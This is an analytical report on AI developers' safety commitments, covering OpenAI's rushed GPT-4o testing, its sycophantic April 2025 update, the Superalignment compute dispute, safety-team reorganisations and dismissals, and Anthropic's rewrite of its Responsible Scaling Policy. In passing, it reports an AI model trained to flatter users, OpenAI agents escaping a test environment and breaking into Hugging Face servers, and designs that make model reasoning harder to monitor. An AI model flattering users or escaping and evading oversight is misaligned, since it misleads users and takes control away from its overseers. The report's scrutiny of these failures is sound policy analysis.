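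If the New Yorker is right, Microsoft broke a procedure it had agreed with OpenAI. The procedure was probably not yet a public safety commitment, since Microsoft later wrote that the companies had set up the board in 2021, well before any outside commitment required one. Microsoft's published principles remained in force throughout, but the former ethics staff thought the company had not provided the people needed to apply them. If they were right, the principles were left unfunded, though Microsoft said its overall investment in this work was growing.

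### About a week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged to the White House that it would test new models before releasing them. It also published its Preparedness Framework, which included tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework's first major use was for GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Three unnamed sources told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to meet a launch date set by company leaders. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Post's report, which the Sun Journal carried, said the tests took one week. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, later reported nine days.

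OpenAI confirmed part of this account. A member of its preparedness team said that the week was long enough to complete the tests but that the schedule had been "squeezed". Staff had booked evaluators in several cities, held dry runs, and agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-head of a different safety team days later, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

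Other testing lasted much longer, with more than 100 outside testers working on versions of the model from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Some of that work came after the launch, though part of this later testing may have concerned audio and visual features that OpenAI had held back. The system card states that a model can be released only if its risk score is "medium" or lower. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, so in May outsiders had to rely on the company's assurance that it had followed this rule.

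It is fairest to say that OpenAI kept both promises, because neither set a minimum testing time and the company says it finished the tests. But it kept them narrowly, having warned its safety advisory group that time to analyse the results would be limited. A promise to test is worth much less if nobody has time to act on a bad result, although the fallback plan partly addressed that concern.

After the launch, OpenAI said it would allow more time for future reviews. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that evaluators of new models were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this "reckless". Windows Central, covering the same report, said testers might have less than a week for o3, a more capable model than GPT-4o. If these reports are right, OpenAI broke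 its promise of more time, but the sources are anonymous and the company had never said how much more it would allow.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because members of the public were already using it through Microsoft's Bing for part of those six months. Automated tests may also have let evaluators do more in a day by 2025. But OpenAI had no close rival while it was testing GPT-4 and had several by 2025, and in the racing model, a developer becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks.

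### The update that flattered users

ChatGPT's next well-documented failure came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

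OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and each answer's rating is a weighted average of its quality and user approval. With invented scores, an honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

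| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once approval counts for more than a third of the rating, training favours flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Two changes that each added 0.2 to approval's weight would look harmless separately, but together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI similarly explained that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

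OpenAI then gave candidate versions to a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that users preferred a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The trial was a poor check on flattery because it measured much the same approval that training had just rewarded.

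The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but said none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to launch based on the user trial, and later called this "the wrong call".

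Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began fully restoring an earlier version from March, which took about 24 hours. But the March version was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

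OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had not promised to test for it, and the tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users. "Left unfunded" is the closest of the five outcomes, because OpenAI had published the aim without building the test. It then made a stronger promise, to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even if users liked the model and the only evidence was testers' judgement.

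GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, flattered users less, and some found it cold. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Less than six months earlier, OpenAI had promised to overrule favourable user data when testers had doubts.

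### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued OpenAI and Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that they blamed GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency to flatter. He died two weeks before the HH update, so their case concerns the model's design more generally. More suits followed in November, and a lawyer for those plaintiffs told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o to dominate the market, without adequate safeguards.

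A San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 cases, on hold until a trial judge took over. By June there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Zane Shamblin's parents are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter, their lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

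These are allegations, and it is hard to link the deaths to the rushed week in May 2024. The tests OpenAI shortened covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so another month of them would probably not have revealed that the model encouraged vulnerable users. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they can show that OpenAI knew about this danger and chose not to test for it. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tested an earlier model's answers about suicide and eating disorders and found some disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

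### Whether early release finds what tests miss

Companies often defend early release by saying that laboratory tests can't anticipate everything users will do. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Microsoft learned more about Bing's behaviour in very long chats after people began using it, and OpenAI's users recognised HH's flattery within hours, although the company's automated tests had missed it.

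Rare problems are hard to find in a small trial. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT may not have caused them. OpenAI and MIT had earlier studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. A random group of that size would have about a 50% chance of including nobody with such signs, while a group of a million would include about 700 people with them.

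But in three of these cases someone had noticed at least part of the problem before the general release. Google's reviewers thought Bard was unsafe, a user had complained about Sydney, and OpenAI's testers disliked HH. Managers already had these warnings and gave them too little weight, so more information from the public would not have helped. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues in March 2023 that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. That argument applies whether or not early release teaches the company anything about safety.

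A company that wants to learn from a release can start small, as Microsoft did with Bing, and expand when the results are good, without a fixed launch date. It also has to look for the harm it is worried about. In early 2025 OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users but wasn't yet searching their conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of its first warnings was a run of strange emails that users sent to Sam Altman in March.

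## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's product testers were short of time, and its longer-term safety researchers also lacked enough computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team.

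### What 20% meant

One person familiar with the team's work complained that OpenAI never explained how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

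| Reading of the promise | Total over four years | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 80,000 chip-years | 16,700 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 20,000 chip-years | 4,200 chip-years |
| 2% a year for three years, then 14% | 20,000 chip-years | 1,700 chip-years |

About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI therefore broke the promise under the first reading, but under the third it could have been on schedule until it closed the team.

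The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised share of its total computing would shrink as the company grew. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware trends multiply total computing by 3.75 a year. If OpenAI grew at that rate, 20% of its 2023 computing would be about 5% of the total after one year and 0.4% after three. Setting the chips aside was hardest at the start, when the team was asking for them.

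The team drew on a general computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. Kahn's sources said company leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

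Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation, since OpenAI could have used the same chips to train or run products. Internal politics may also have contributed. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more computing. But another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the failed removal can't be the main cause. We can't tell how many of the chips the team was refused were used to serve customers, because we have no record of where they went.

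### How OpenAI answered

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a respectable scientific position, though it also favours work that the next product needs.

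OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It told US senators that summer that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team. But the 2023 announcement had promised the computing power for work on controlling superintelligence, and the broader definition weakened that promise. If filtering a chatbot's harmful answers also counts, OpenAI could reach 20% largely through work it would have to do anyway to sell the chatbot. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI gave the team far less than 20%, which fell short of the promise unless most of the total was due later. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still show that it had provided the computing power.

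Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their equity in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But while the provision was in force, other former employees' silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

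The team's end suggests that OpenAI was unwilling to give up much computing power to address a danger its current products did not pose. A commentary in Lawfare suggested that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes too far, because the company was still testing new models for such risks, though hurriedly.

### The teams that came next

More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) listed eight, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage resigned in October and that OpenAI closed the team he led, AGI Readiness, which had worked on policies to help the company and society at large. Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish.

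OpenAI had set up a small team called Mission Alignment the month before, under Joshua Achiam. It mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist, a post he left in July. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly gave advice, so closing them weakened the checks on a launch less than cutting the testing teams would have.

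The July 2026 reorganisation did affect the testing teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, whose work as head of safety systems had included tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

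A shared manager can make sure researchers deal with safety problems while a model is still in training. But she also has to settle disputes between the two groups. If she is judged mainly on how quickly new models come out, the safety teams may lose arguments that a separate executive would have taken to Altman.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before its planned share sale. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on the main ChatGPT business, and OpenAI had already closed its video app, Sora.

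An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, its head of safety. Engadget published the same statement in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and apologised for its earlier report. Engadget added that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team, which it understood to be the only change.

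In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate risks. The work continues, but Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, no longer runs it. He now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team.

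That depends on facts that neither side has made public. If the specialists still work together under Jain, "disbanded" is wrong, and the team has lost only its full-time head. If each specialist now belongs to a different group and only sends reports to Jain, the Financial Times is closer to the truth.

The reported link to the share sale is some evidence of commercial pressure, but it is secondhand, and the change probably didn't save much money if everyone kept a job. Speed is a more plausible commercial motive, since fewer departments would have to agree before a launch. The timing raised suspicion because OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After such a failure, a company might reorganise its risk staff to fix what went wrong or to have fewer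 obstacles.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety employees for mishandling sensitive information. A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They describe three quite different situations.

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

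Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Monitoring currently relies heavily on reading the steps a model writes before it answers, and some new designs could make those steps less informative. Balesni says that senior leaders knew of these talks and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access but it didn't, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

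All three deny giving The Information the material for its September article about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They also say they were rumoured inside OpenAI to have shared a memo meant for the board, and that nobody had put this accusation to them.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

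OpenAI's account can't be checked without details about former employees or confidential documents, though the company may have good reasons for not publishing them. Achiam, who had left by then, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he argued that the kind of information involved was crucial to judging such a severe step.

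The researchers' account also has gaps. They have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and Wang's explanation involves an email account, not a safety dispute, so it fits poorly with a single motive for all three dismissals. OpenAI also had not generally dismissed employees for public dissent. By the researchers' count, 394 employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development. The evidence so far does not establish that commercial interests caused the dismissals.

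The dismissals could discourage safety staff, whatever the reason for them. An employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke may decide to tell an outside evaluator as little as possible. In September, Altman had publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Dismissing METR's contact didn't break that promise, but METR would learn much less if the employees it deals with were afraid to answer questions.

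### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned the same week and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. In one case after the Hugging Face incident, monitoring software raised an alarm during a training run but did not stop the model, and staff ended the run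 by hand two and a half hours later.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He recommended the methods of nuclear power plants, which have several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

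Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he helped write the rules and still thought they were not enough. It would apply even if OpenAI kept its promises, because a company can complete every test in its framework and still move too fast to fix the weaknesses it finds. He added that he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Hiring such people would help, but Boeing had many of them, and its managers overruled or ignored their warnings when they threatened the schedule or budget.

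### Close to the work, or able to object

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff among the teams that build models. Specialists in a central department may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and busy engineers may not act on their warnings. A cybersecurity expert who works beside the engineers can notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

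A central team is better at adding up risks. Suppose OpenAI's leaders would delay a launch if the chance of a serious problem exceeded 10%, and specialists in three separate teams each find a 5% chance in their own field. None of them would have grounds to ask for a delay. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious problem is about 14%, and someone who saw all three estimates would object to the launch. Jain could be that person, since the team leaders report to her. She would need to receive the estimates early enough and have the authority to act on them.

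To judge which description fits OpenAI better, it would help to know how many people still spend most of their time on catastrophic risks a year after each reorganisation, including the 25 or so whom OpenAI moved out of Superalignment. Departures alone are a poor guide because other departments lost people too. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, including the chief operating officer.

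The share of computing power that safety work receives would be even more informative if OpenAI separated research on future systems from routine product tests. If safety staff grew while their share of computing power shrank, they might be able to write reports but not run the experiments they need. OpenAI could also publish how many requests for chips it refused, since refusals showed that the Superalignment team was in trouble long before the company closed it.

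The most direct evidence would be whether safety staff can delay a launch. OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026, after the Preparedness changes, so someone there could still delay a launch, but the company has not said who made the decision. Outsiders also need to know how often company leaders refused safety staff's requests for more time, which announced delays don't show.

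## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. This could cost it far more than OpenAI's promise to give its safety researchers a share of its computing power. Anthropic's promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

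### A pledge with a growing exception

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards against misuse and theft into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need the strict protections of ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to fill in the details as models improved. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the central commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could not meet the required level.

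Under the original exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader competitor clause, which no longer required the rival to be malicious. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The rival's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic's contribution to that risk had to be small. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The pledge still applied if Anthropic couldn't identify such a rival.

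Anthropic also made smaller changes. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

A more important change came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this promise in 2023 when he told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Anthropic dropped it about two months before first activating ASL-3, and promised instead to reconsider its thresholds at each upgrade.

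In May 2025, the month of that activation, Anthropic also decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could steal one, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to take effect.

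Still, the policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and to activate ASL-3 even though it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed this at reasonable cost. It doubted that the same would be true of higher levels, so we can infer little from its success with ASL-3 about whether it would have accepted an expensive pause.

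### What version 3.0 kept and what it gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

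Anthropic still promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, anonymous channels for reporting violations, and a ban on contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether it had followed its main procedures.

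The strongest safeguards became recommendations for the industry. At each threshold, a developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. For models with the most dangerous abilities, it should probably also have security that can stop a government from stealing their weights. Anthropic said it would encourage every developer to meet these standards but could not commit to meeting them alone.

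A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists Anthropic's safety goals. The company calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is falling short. It has met several. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so meeting the goals is some evidence that safety work can survive commercial pressure. But Anthropic chose goals it expected to achieve, and missing one would not stop a launch.

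Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports cover some models that only employees can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument that its models won't pursue harmful goals into eight claims and lists ways the assessment could be wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a report is adequate. The board and the company's trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

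In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic says it will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
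|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

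Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause unless it could show that a careless rival made the pause pointless. Now it can go ahead unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. Developers keep much of their work secret, so the evidence will often be unclear. The old policy required a pause in those cases, and the new one doesn't. The remaining promises also constrain Anthropic least when a careless rival is close behind, which is when models of AI races predict the deepest cuts to safety.

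Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, though it had always been free to do so. Later that month it let its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports. It also lets Anthropic restrict the complete reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all regular staff could read them. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

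### The threshold for automated AI research

The rules on AI that does AI research show most clearly what changed.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security and make an affirmative case that it has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
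| 2.2, higher threshold | A model can dramatically accelerate AI progress | Have at least ASL-4 security, against theft by governments, and probably make a similar case |
| 3.0 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue its Roadmap goals and publish its findings, with outside review |

An affirmative case had to explain why the remaining risk from a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, was acceptable. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and continue anyway if it believes the benefits justify the risk.

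Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models hadn't crossed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Under the old rules, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise.

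This timing is suspicious, but Anthropic had not rushed the rewrite through in two weeks. Drake Thomas, an employee, said that staff had discussed such a policy since January 2025. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, which covered much of what an affirmative case would have needed, so dropping the lower threshold probably saved the company little. The security required at the higher threshold would have been much more expensive.

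Anthropic also had to clarify the new threshold, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed of AI progress. In April it specified the second. Version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

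If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold in a year. With computing power still growing threefold, the total improvement would be 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress and short of the 81-fold threshold. Algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal speed, to reach the threshold.

Version 3.4 also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, because it wants to detect self-improvement that is likely to keep speeding up. Alternatively, Anthropic can meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

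Anthropic's duties had weakened by the time it declared the threshold met in November 2026. Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by governments for a model past the nearest equivalent threshold, but under version 3.4 Anthropic only recommends that security. This could easily have decided whether it paused. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't think Anthropic should slow down merely because it can't prevent theft, even past the old higher threshold, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his posts.

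### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's argument for the change begins with the fact that any developer's model could cause a catastrophe, so the danger depends on all of them. One company's restraint can still reduce that danger. As an invented example, if two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 10%. The pause would fail to reduce the danger only if it raised the other developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to at least 19%.

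Anthropic thinks a pause could make matters worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether it would depends on how long the pause lasts, how close the rivals are and how much less careful they are. Anthropic would probably have lost its place among the leaders if it had paused for a year in 2026, but it might not have if it had paused for a month. In Gan's illustrative race, one lab's restraint still made catastrophe less likely. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

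Anthropic has since shown that a company can hold back releases on its own. On 30 November it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This only partly tests the argument, because a company can stop releasing models and still use them for research.

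Anthropic also argues that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, feared that the company would "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier of the technology". Some dangers appear first in the most capable models, and revenue pays for the chips that safety researchers use. But a pause would not take away Anthropic's existing models or staff, and the company had influence before when it was not in the lead. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, when it was a much smaller competitor.

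Karnofsky's most original point is that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause. The tests are inconclusive enough to allow this. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

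Later events support Karnofsky. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, by which time doing so no longer required it to pause. But Anthropic could also have reduced the temptation to avoid such a declaration by letting outside evaluators decide when it had crossed a threshold. Removing the pause requirement makes it easier to declare honestly, but it also means that a declaration has fewer consequences.

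Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They considered three options: pausing, keeping the pledge but using the competitor clause to avoid a pause, and openly giving up the pledge. They preferred openly giving it up, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

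Their comparison leaves out some intermediate options that they suggest elsewhere in the commentary. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval to release especially capable models, without committing to a long pause. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the public had lost a useful alarm. A pause would have shown governments that a leading developer was seriously worried, while a report that describes unacceptable risk and then justifies a launch is much easier to ignore. Chris Painter of METR raised a related concern, that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

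Karnofsky replied to critics that there was no broad political will to slow AI down. But political will depends partly on what developers say. If competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a safeguard it considered valuable, it had good reason to campaign loudly for rules that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic did too little of this in early 2026, given its own argument.

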